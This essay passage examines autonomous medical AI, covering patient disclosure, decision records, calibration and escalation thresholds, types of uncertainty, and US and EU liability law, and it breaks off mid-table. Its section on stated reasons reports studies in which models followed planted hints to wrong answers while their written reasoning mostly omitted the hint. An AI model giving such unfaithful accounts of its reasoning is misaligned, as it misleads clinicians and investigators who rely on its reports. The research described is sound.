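Patients whose X-rays ChestLink clears may have no right under the EU's AI Act to know that no radiologist looked at the images, although data protection law might give them one. The Act requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. That duty covers a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. The Act also requires that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, but that rule doesn't cover software that only reads X-rays.

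The problem is more acute where there is no clinician to turn to. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe a lack of transparency at two levels in autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa. Even developers may be unable to explain how a model reached its output, and patients may not be told that software is making the decision. Better explanations of the model would not solve the second problem.

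Their clearest case is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with CAD4TB, software that looks for signs of the disease on chest X-rays. In an early validation study there, its area under the curve was 0.84, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it 84% of the time. A practical guide to such software presents it as a replacement for human readers in places that have none. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check.

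Studies in Zambia found that AI could screen accurately for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis, but Brown and Yamoah found nothing in them about what patients knew. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and recommend whether to seek care. A chatbot may be the only advice some users get before they decide whether to travel to a clinic.

Brown and Yamoah collected no data from patients or clinics, and they describe their proposals as hypotheses. A validation study that doesn't mention consent is weak evidence about what health workers told people. The paper is more convincing when it shows that national AI strategies in all three countries contain no enforceable duty to inform patients or offer them a human review.

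They propose three minimum requirements. Patients should learn, in plain words and in their own language, that software is making the assessment. Patients or a clinician should be able to have a human review the output before it takes effect. Explanations should suit their audience, so a clinician might get local validation results and a patient a simple account of what the software found. They also prefer a sentence from a health worker to a long consent form that few people can read.

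The first requirement takes little effort to meet and is hard to object to, but it doesn't make consent fully free. Consent normally depends on understanding a procedure and being able to refuse it, and patients who live a day's journey from the nearest radiologist may get no reading at all if they refuse the software. Their agreement still counts, as it does when people consent to treatment by the only surgeon in a district, but a health ministry can't treat high acceptance as evidence that patients are satisfied with the software's accuracy.

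Even without scarcity, consent also has a limit in tuberculosis care, because a patient whose case the software misses may infect relatives and neighbours who never agreed to its use. Their protection has to come from testing and monitoring, however well the clinic informs the patient.

Brown and Yamoah's requirement for human review seems to conflict with the reason for using the software, which is that there are too few humans. A remote reader could resolve part of the conflict. Suppose a screening programme takes 200 X-rays a day and a radiologist in another city has time to check 30. If 5% of patients ask for a review, the radiologist can check those ten X-rays and 20 others.

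Those 20 should be a random sample of the X-rays the software cleared. Patients who ask for a review will tend to be those who understood the notice and felt able to question the result. Brown and Yamoah worry that protection depends on whether a patient happens to know about the software. A random sample would also include people who didn't know they could ask.

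## Records and confidence estimates for individual decisions

Suppose a chatbot renews a prescription for a blood thinner and the patient then bleeds badly. To find out what the software did, the family needs a decision record, which is a log of the inputs, software version, confidence, output and action for one case. The model card doesn't contain this information because the vendor wrote the card before the patient made the request.

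### What a decision record should contain

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose that hospitals review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications. One of their illustrative cases involves methotrexate, which people with arthritis usually take once a week and which can be fatal if taken daily. The patient's medication history is incomplete, and the AI accepts the daily dose the patient reports from a pill bottle when recommending a refill.

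If a real patient died this way, the pharmacy might have printed the wrong label, the patient might have misread a correct one, a database might have failed to supply the history, or the software might have ignored a conflict between its sources. Different people would be at fault in each case, and an investigator could tell the cases apart only by seeing what the software received.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a format for recording each use of a medical AI model. It has nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as confidence scores, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The record format in *ClinGuard* (2026) also includes the rules the software applied, the level of risk and the human approvals the case required. The table below combines the two formats and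 adds the escalation threshold.

| Field | What it could reveal in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Case identifier and times | Which refill this was, and what happened before and after it |
| Software version and settings | Whether the vendor had just changed something |
| Inputs, exactly as received | Whether the label said "daily" and whether the history was missing |
| Rules and sources applied | Whether the software checked how often patients should take the drug |
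| Output | What the clinician or pharmacy received |
| Confidence and threshold | Why the software did or didn't escalate the case |
| Human actions | Who saw the case, what was on the screen, and what they changed |
| Outcome | Whether the patient took the drug and what happened |

The record should keep the original inputs as well as any summary, since language models tend to make clinical text sound more certain when they rewrite it. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models most often did this by dropping words such as "possible" from phrases like "possible pneumonia".

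Outsiders also need to be able to trust the record. *ClinGuard* includes a separate data layer for verifying that each entry is authentic and in the right order. This verification matters most when one company is both vendor and deployer, as Doctronic is, because that company would otherwise be the only keeper of any evidence against it.

Records can also reveal failures that nobody at the bedside could see. Doctors can complain about a false alarm, but they have no sign when a model fails to raise one. At a hospital in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the output of an intensive care model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, using it on 212 patients. The model's risk estimates fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from less than two hours to more than 22 hours, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

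Storing everything is expensive, so MedLog allows hospitals to keep detailed traces for only a sample of cases and to delete data on a schedule. A random sample is enough to estimate an error rate, but an injured patient needs the record of their own case. It would therefore make sense to keep the basic fields for every case and sample only the bulky ones. Hospitals would also have to keep records for years if harm from an error, such as a missed cancer, could take years to appear.

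Mui and colleagues recommend treating missing logs, an unknown software version or an output that nobody can reproduce as faults in their own right when relevant to the case. That seems right, because otherwise a vendor could benefit from keeping poor records. Their framework is largely untested. Two reviewers classified all five of its example cases the same way, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors.

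### Calibration and escalation

The confidence field matters before an accident too, because autonomous systems can use it to decide which cases to escalate. This depends on calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For every confidence level p, a calibrated system satisfies:

P(output is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

If it gives 1,000 outputs with 90% confidence, about 900 are right. Escalation based on confidence then works as follows:

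1. The software produces an output and a confidence score for each case.
2. The vendor groups past cases by score and compares each group's average score with its accuracy. If outputs with scores around 97% are right only 90% of the time, the software is overconfident.
3. The vendor corrects the scale, in this example by converting 97% to 90%.
4. Someone sets a threshold, which should be higher when errors are more dangerous.
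5. Outputs above the threshold take effect, and the software sends the other cases to a clinician.
6. Auditors check a sample of the cases above the threshold, since calibration can change when the patients or the software do.

Suppose a prescribing service receives 10,000 requests and 8,000 pass the threshold. The vendor believes 0.5% of those 8,000 decisions are wrong, but the software is overconfident and the true figure is 3%.

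| | As the vendor believes | If the software is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that pass | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Error rate among them | 0.5% | 3% |
| Errors that reach patients | 40 | 240 |
| Errors expected in a 5% audit (400 cases) | 2 | 12 |

Clinicians see 2,000 escalated cases either way, so they cannot detect the extra 200 errors from their workload. An audit would probably reveal them, if the auditors can recognise them.

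Besides being calibrated, the scores must separate good outputs from bad ones. Software that gave every output a score of 90% and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could pick out its mistakes. Correcting the scale, as in step 3, wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the ranking of the cases.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A model can have low confidence for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, for example because its training data included few patients like this one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself. If two antidepressants suit a patient equally well, more training data won't produce a single right answer.

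LaRocco and colleagues argue that what a clinician sees in an escalated case should depend on why it was escalated. If the case is ambiguous, the software should list the competing options, since its analysis still has a sound basis. If the model has no sound basis for analyzing the case, the software should show only the patient's clinical data, because any recommendation would be close to a guess and automation bias might lead the clinician to follow it.

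This is sensible, but withholding advice can also influence clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. On the diagnoses where the AI was usually wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. They were right 55% of the time when the software replaced its prediction with a message saying that it deferred to them.

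The message also shifted clinicians' mistakes toward undertreatment. They failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. All had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral expressed no opinion about the diagnosis, but some may still have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The software also displayed its other predictions, which may have drawn attention away from the missing one, so a system that withheld all predictions might not have this effect. In an exploratory analysis, the increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and two points among those who had.

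### What 136 prescribers said

In June 2026, LaRocco and colleagues published a survey about AI that prescribes without a clinician's approval. They recruited 136 US prescribers through email lists at several institutions. Three quarters were physicians, most of the rest were nurse practitioners, and 86% of the prescribers already used AI at work.

Support for autonomous prescribing was low. Autonomous refills of low-risk drugs had 23.5% support for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them. No more than about 5% supported autonomous refills of high-risk drugs or new prescriptions of any kind.

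The main finding is that 67.4% of respondents would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation. This group may include people who oppose AI prescribing under all conditions, since none of the question's other three answers suited them better. Respondents rated a system with uncalibrated escalation as less safe than one with no escalation, perhaps because unreliable escalation gives false reassurance. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the escalation threshold, though no alternative won a majority.

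The survey described the two kinds of uncertainty without naming them and asked what the screen should show:

| Preferred display | Several drugs are defensible | Few similar patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Preferences shifted in the direction the researchers expected, but more than a third still wanted to see options from a model with little relevant experience.

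Respondents then considered four scenarios in which an AI system issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. They rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the AI company, regulator, health system, clinician and patient each were.

| AI's confidence | Clinician's involvement | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None, and the AI didn't communicate its confidence | Organisations rated well above individuals |
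| High | None, and the AI didn't communicate its confidence | AI company rated 0.29 points higher than in the low-confidence case |
| Low | Saw the AI's confidence, agreed and recorded why | Weakest evidence of a gap between organisations and individuals |
| High | Saw the AI's confidence, agreed and recorded why | Clinician rated 0.16 points lower than in the low-confidence case |

On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals in all four scenarios. However, the average for individuals combines the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was always the lowest even though the patient had consented to the use of AI, so it doesn't show that respondents considered the clinician less responsible than each organisation. In a chart caption, LaRocco and colleagues themselves make an exception for cases that the AI escalated.

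They conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the AI's confidence and make an informed judgement. The scenarios can't establish this, because the clinician's review and agreement changed along with the disclosure. Respondents may have held the clinician responsible for approving the prescription.

Most respondents came from a single university-linked hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for rural clinics or telehealth companies. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer, and the researchers suspect some negative bias. The survey measures what prescribers want and provides no direct evidence that the proposed safeguards would prevent harm.

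### Whether the safeguards leave any autonomy

LaRocco and colleagues propose three minimum conditions for autonomous prescribing: calibrated escalation, separate communication of the two kinds of uncertainty, and a traceable account of each decision. They claim that meeting these conditions "collapses much of what 'autonomy' conventionally means", because the resulting system looks more like a closely supervised support tool than an independent agent.

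The prescribing service above suggests otherwise. Of its 10,000 requests, 8,000 take effect without a clinician seeing them first, so for those patients the system is autonomous however good its records are. The records help investigators afterwards, and the display of uncertainty affects only the 2,000 escalated cases. The threshold is the only condition that directly reduces autonomy, and how much it does so depends on how many cases fall below it.

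Weak software may have to refer nearly every case to a doctor. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models that read images and state their confidence. The models looked for tumours or other gross abnormalities in single slices of brain scans. On slices from patients treated for a brain tumour, no confidence threshold gave any model an error rate of 5% or less, so a hospital that insisted on that limit would have to send every slice to a radiologist. At a limit of 10%, one model could have decided 24.4% of slices and the others at most 2.5%.

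The claim is therefore true of poor software and becomes less true as software improves. It could also mislead managers into thinking that clinicians supervise the 8,000 requests that pass.

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, suggest sending doubtful cases from a cheap model to a stronger one before involving a person. This could reduce the number of cases that reach clinicians, but no person would review the cases that the stronger model settles. According to research on medical questions cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), this approach may not save money if the decision to pass a case on depends on the same confidence score.

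### Confident errors

A threshold can't stop an error that the software makes with high confidence. One model in the brain scan study would have met a 20% error limit on healthy volunteers without escalating anything. On the patients' scans, it missed 96% of the slices with a tumour or treatment-related changes. The model rarely reported an abnormality in anyone, so it appeared accurate when everyone was healthy. A vendor that validated its threshold mainly on healthy people could therefore choose the most dangerous model.

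*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports more mixed results. When the researchers split gastrointestinal images at random between training and testing, the software was right about every image in the quarter it was most confident about. When the image resolution changed, accuracy was 68% across all images and 85% in the most confident quarter, but the software still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images.

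Missing information is a particular problem for chatbots, which depend on what patients tell them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was well calibrated overall, with average confidence of 81% and accuracy of 83%. The researchers then replaced the correct answer to each question with the option "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69%, which would have triggered some escalations. But it gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, up from 3.4%.

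The result is a good reason not to rely on confidence alone, although an exam question without its correct answer is an artificial test and stronger models have appeared since. Mui and colleagues recommend a fixed check on how often a prescription says to take methotrexate. A rule that blocks daily doses for arthritis would stop such a refill even if the language model were 99% confident in it.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

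The displays that LaRocco and colleagues propose also require software to determine why it is uncertain, which may be harder than determining that it is uncertain. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that experts don't agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose that only two theories fit the data after training, one on which a patient certainly has a disease and one on which the patient certainly doesn't. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible theories, but close to zero if it depends on how many theories remain plausible.

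Estimates of the model's ignorance and of the ambiguity in the data also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the correlation between the two estimates was 0.8 to 0.999. A screen that relied on such estimates would often fail to distinguish an ambiguous case from an unfamiliar one. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that common methods understate the model's ignorance and overstate the ambiguity in the data. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a clinician would see a list of options when the model had no good basis for any of them.

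The correlation isn't conclusive, though. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that accurate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty should correlate if the two really do occur together. Rare diseases, for instance, may be both unfamiliar to the model and hard to diagnose. Training separate parts of a model to estimate each kind has also produced much weaker correlations on five benchmarks, according to *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026).

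Some uncertainty fits neither category well. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty can remain after any amount of the usual data even when it isn't inherent in the case, and that one observation of a different kind would remove it. A plausible example is a patient on a blood thinner who may have failing kidneys. One blood test could settle the question even if a million more chat transcripts might not. In such cases, telling the clinician which test is missing would be more useful than classifying the uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly want chatbots to ask follow-up questions when a user has left something out.

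### Stated reasons and real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. This text explains a decision only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning, then removed those parts one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the models' stated reasoning than it seems, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who lost one clue might also give the same answer.

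Their other main test is more convincing. When the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did. In a clinic, a mistaken diagnosis in an old referral letter might act as such a hint, and the written reasoning might not mention the letter.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically relevant details in exam questions, such as a patient's age or whether a condition was acute or chronic. In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning didn't mention the new detail and its answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the changed questions they reviewed. The failure to mention the change is more troubling,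 as when one model continued to discuss acute mountain sickness after the question had changed to the chronic form. Most of the 14 models were small, and the researchers couldn't see the reasoning of the commercial ones, so the 72.9% figure may not apply to the best systems.

An investigator should treat a system's written reasons for a decision as another output, and test them by experiment. If the record contains the exact inputs, settings and software version, the investigator can remove one input, such as the referral letter, run the case again and see whether the answer changes. This may take many runs, because language models can give different answers to the same input. The test also requires the vendor to keep old versions working, which keeping a record doesn't guarantee.

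## Who is liable for harm under present law

Rerunning a case may show what the software did, but a court must also decide who should pay for the harm. Suppose a hospital's software reports a chest X-ray as normal although it shows an early lung cancer. A year later, a doctor finds the tumour, which has spread, and the patient dies. The family's chances in court depend partly on whether a radiologist studied the X-ray, signed the report without looking at the image, or was never involved.

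### One missed cancer at three degrees of autonomy

According to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, anyone suing for negligence in the United States must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The causal link is hard to prove in many cancer cases because the plaintiff usually has to show that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome.

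If the radiologist studied the X-ray and agreed with the software, the family must show that a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. The mistake alone isn't enough, since careful radiologists miss some cancers.

If the radiologist signed the report without looking at the image, a breach is much easier to prove, especially if a decision record shows that the image was open for four seconds. But the radiologist can still argue that a proper reading would have missed the tumour too. A patient with a very subtle tumour might therefore lose the case whether or not the radiologist looked, because missing such a tumour after a proper reading isn't careless, and skipping the reading didn't change the outcome.

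If no radiologist was involved, there is nobody to sue for misreading the image. The doctor who ordered the X-ray might still be liable if the patient's symptoms called for a CT scan regardless of what the X-ray showed.

The hospital can be sued in all three situations. It is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can be negligent itself. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that a hospital had caused harm by failing to update a surgical microscope's software. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. A family could similarly argue that the hospital failed to monitor its X-ray software, or gave its radiologists too many images to read properly.

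The table shows what the family would have to prove against each defendant, in addition to showing that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

| The radiologist | Claim against the radiologist | Claim against the hospital | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the X-ray | A careful radiologist would have seen the tumour | Its radiologist was negligent, or it chose or maintained the software carelessly | A defect or careless design contributed to the miss, even though a radiologist checked the result |
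| Signed without looking | Signing was careless, and a real reading would have found the tumour | The same, or its workload left no time for real review | The same, even though a radiologist was formally responsible |
| Never saw the X-ray | Usually none for the reading | It used the software outside its tested scope or failed to monitor it | A defect or careless design, testing or warning caused the miss |

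The closest decided case to a clinician signing off on software output without reading it is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). According to FindLaw, two family physicians owned a clinic that licensed HeartWise's program for preventing cardiovascular disease. Mello and Guha report that HeartWise's software classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial, on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion independently. The negligence claim against the developer failed because its licence left final decisions to the physicians and the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law.

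The ruling is a warning to doctors who sign without checking, though the court only allowed a trial and did not decide liability. It also suggests that patients or their families may have no malpractice claim over an autonomous system's reading if the developer isn't a health care provider and no clinician is involved. However, a vendor whose product replaces the physician could hardly argue that the physician made the final decision.

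Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. None of the decisions they describe involves software that diagnosed a patient without a clinician. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from conventional software. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* also finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

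### American obstacles to suing the vendor

American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, so product liability may not be available even when no clinician was involved. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most decisions suggest that intangible information isn't a product, as do the second and third Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American injury law. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha cite, a court dismissed claims of defective design, reasoning that algorithms aren't products and that liability might interfere with free speech.

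*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, is more favourable to patients. A doctor ordered continuous monitoring of Michael Taylor's blood oxygen after surgery, but accidentally entered an order that began at 10 a.m. the next day. Taylor suffered brain damage. His grandmother sued Cerner, which made the ordering software, for $50 million, alleging two design defects and a failure to warn users about them. A separate suit against the doctor's employer and the hospital was settled.

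A lower court had ruled for Cerner without a trial. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one, holding that a jury could find both defects and that an injury can have more than one cause (Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Cerner ordered to stand trial in brain damage lawsuit*). The second holding matters for the missed cancer because a radiologist's carelessness would not automatically clear the vendor. But the court did not find the software defective, its opinion is unpublished and so not binding, and the software was an ordering screen rather than AI.

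Even where software counts as a product, a plaintiff has to identify what is wrong with it. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggled when they could show only that the software had made an error. Most states also require plaintiffs to show a reasonable, safer alternative design and prove that the injury was foreseeable.

It is hard to hold a vendor liable for a missed diagnosis when its software is accurate. If X-ray software has 99% sensitivity, it misses one in 100 abnormal X-rays while working as designed. A patient's family could propose a stricter threshold for reporting an X-ray as normal, but the vendor would reply that this would send many more normal X-rays to radiologists. A very good autonomous system could therefore injure a predictable number of people without its vendor owing them anything. Careful radiologists also make mistakes for which nobody pays, though a family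 can at least question a radiologist about what happened.

The learned intermediary rule is a further obstacle. Under this rule, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. For example, if a vendor warns in its instructions that its software often misses tumours behind the heart, and a radiologist was responsible for the X-ray, the vendor can argue that this was enough, even if the radiologist never read the warning.

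That argument is weaker if no radiologist was involved. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* (2020), a law firm's alert to manufacturers, warned that they could lose this defence if their software overrode or bypassed physicians' decisions. It cites no case, so this is a prediction, and a vendor might still argue that it had warned the hospital. The firm advised manufacturers to tell users that a physician should review every AI decision. Vendors therefore have a reason to claim human review to limit their liability, as well as to get a lower device class.

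Preemption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law, can block a claim against the vendor. Whether it does depends on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, unless the maker had broken federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims about a device that the FDA had cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an older one.

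Most AI devices have taken the clearance route, so preemption is unlikely to protect their vendors from every claim. The retinal camera took a third route, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and neither ruling addressed that route. No court appears to have applied preemption to an autonomous diagnostic system. If a court applied the principle in *Riegel* to a system with premarket approval, patients would have the weakest claims against the product that the FDA had examined most thoroughly, while the vendor of a chatbot that the FDA had never reviewed would not have this defence.

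Contracts can also move losses from the vendor to the hospital. Saenz and colleagues note that developers may cap their total liability to a hospital, or require the hospital to cover their losses (indemnify them) when it or its staff are at fault. Suppose a jury awards a patient's family $4 million against the hospital, and the hospital blames the software. If the licence caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee of $150,000, the hospital has to pay at least $3.85 million itself.

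The family didn't sign the licence, so the cap doesn't limit what they can claim directly from the vendor. But as *Sampson* shows, a licence can weaken the patient's claim by giving physicians the final decision.

Mello and Guha think hospitals can negotiate better terms because many developers are competing for their contracts and data. They suggest that developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. This division is sensible but would be hard to apply if a hospital's choice of threshold turned a borderline output into a missed cancer. The AMA's proposed liability framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

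There is some evidence that courts are becoming more willing to hold AI companies responsible. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, describes a nationwide trend in this direction. He was talking about AI in general, though, and medical software is more complicated because there is often a doctor to blame.

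### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

EU law gives patients a more direct claim against the vendor. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Both impose strict liability, so the patient must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the vendor was careless.

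Clifford Chance's *AI Enabled Medical Devices*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, explains that the revised directive expressly covers software, including AI, whether it is sold alone or inside another product, so the American dispute over whether software counts as a product does not arise. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. A breach of the device rules could therefore help prove a defect, as could a breach of the AI Act's requirements on logging and human oversight once they apply to medical devices in 2028.

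Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale if the product was still under its control. Ampovska's *From user to manufacturer* explains that this covers updates the manufacturer supplies, authorises or consents to, but not a third party's software merely because the manufacturer made it technically possible to connect it. If the vendor's March update made the X-ray software miss more tumours, the vendor couldn't escape liability by showing that the version it sold in January was sound. Clifford Chance adds that a manufacturer may also be liable for behaviour that an AI system learns after sale.

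A hospital can also become a manufacturer. Ampovska argues that this happens when it substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control, in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and that creates or increases a hazard. If a hospital overrode the software's safety limits so that it would clear more X-rays, the hospital could face strict liability for abnormalities missed as a result. Choosing a threshold within the range the vendor had tested probably wouldn't make the hospital a manufacturer.

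Two other changes make it easier for the family to prove its claim. If the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the order is necessary and proportionate and protects trade secrets. The vendor may also have to prepare documents that make the evidence easier to understand. If it doesn't comply, the court may presume that the product was defective.

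The court may also presume a defect, a causal link or both when they would be excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the software is complex. The directive still requires the family to show that the defect or link is likely. Clifford Chance describes this standard as possibility, which is lower. The vendor can rebut either presumption with evidence.

Under the directive, the family of the patient whose cancer was missed could ask for the software's record of the case, its test results on similar tumours, and a history of its updates. If these showed that the software often missed tumours in that part of the lung, they might be enough to establish a defect. If they showed that it missed only one abnormal X-ray in 100, as the vendor had stated, the court would still have to decide how much safety the patient was entitled to expect, because a wrong answer is not automatically a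 defect.

A radiologist's failure to look doesn't remove the vendor's liability for a defect. Hogan Lovells' *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules* explains that claims against clinicians and hospitals as users of the software still depend mainly on national rules that require fault. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI but decided in February 2025 to withdraw them. If the software had no defect and everyone who used it was careful, the family could receive nothing under the current rules.

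Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In spring 2026, Clifford Chance reported that transposition was still under discussion and that manufacturers worried national versions would diverge or, in countries such as France and Germany, exceed the directive's requirements. Ampovska notes that the German government produced a draft in December 2025. Delay would matter to patients because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but this might not create a new right to evidence.

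### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that reach a verdict can take years, so researchers have used invented cases to test how people judge those involving AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published two such experiments about radiologists in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and *Nature Health* in 2026.

The first had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants considered a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, after which the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI, while in the other four the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were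 or were not told how often it made mistakes.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that, in the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist had disagreed. In both cases, participants blamed the radiologist less often when the AI had made the same mistake.

The second experiment used the brain bleed case with 282 new participants (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). In both versions, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist wrongly rejected the flag. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's answer in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. The table combines these results with figures from Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of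 engagement* (2026) for the earlier brain bleed case, which had 652 participants.

| Experiment | What participants read | Share deciding against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM AI* | No AI | 56.3% |
| *NEJM AI* | AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| *NEJM AI* | AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| *Nature Health* | AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
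| *Nature Health* | AI flagged the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

If the five groups in the first experiment were about equal in size, each had around 130 people. The difference of nearly 17 percentage points between no AI and an AI flag would then have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the effect of the flag is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The drop after participants learned about false alarms is larger, at 24 points. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore have good reason to show a jury the vendor's error figures, which is easier if the vendor has to publish them.

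The second experiment suggests that reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer could protect radiologists as well as patients. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the researchers' suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That description doesn't fit well with a radiologist who had rejected the AI's answer, and the study did not examine participants' reasons. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice. The study also didn't test whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality, as AJMC (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat the missed cancer in the X-ray example.

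These percentages are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting verdicts. Participants judged a written case, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the evidence. Every version of the case included a radiologist, so the experiments provide no evidence about how jurors would treat an autonomous system.

Experiments about treatment also suggest that agreeing with AI protects doctors. Legal scholars had predicted that a doctor who followed wrong AI advice to depart from standard care would risk liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* The team later repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,808 people in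 this later study in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose had harmed her. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average rating for each dose the doctor gave.

| Doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
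|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
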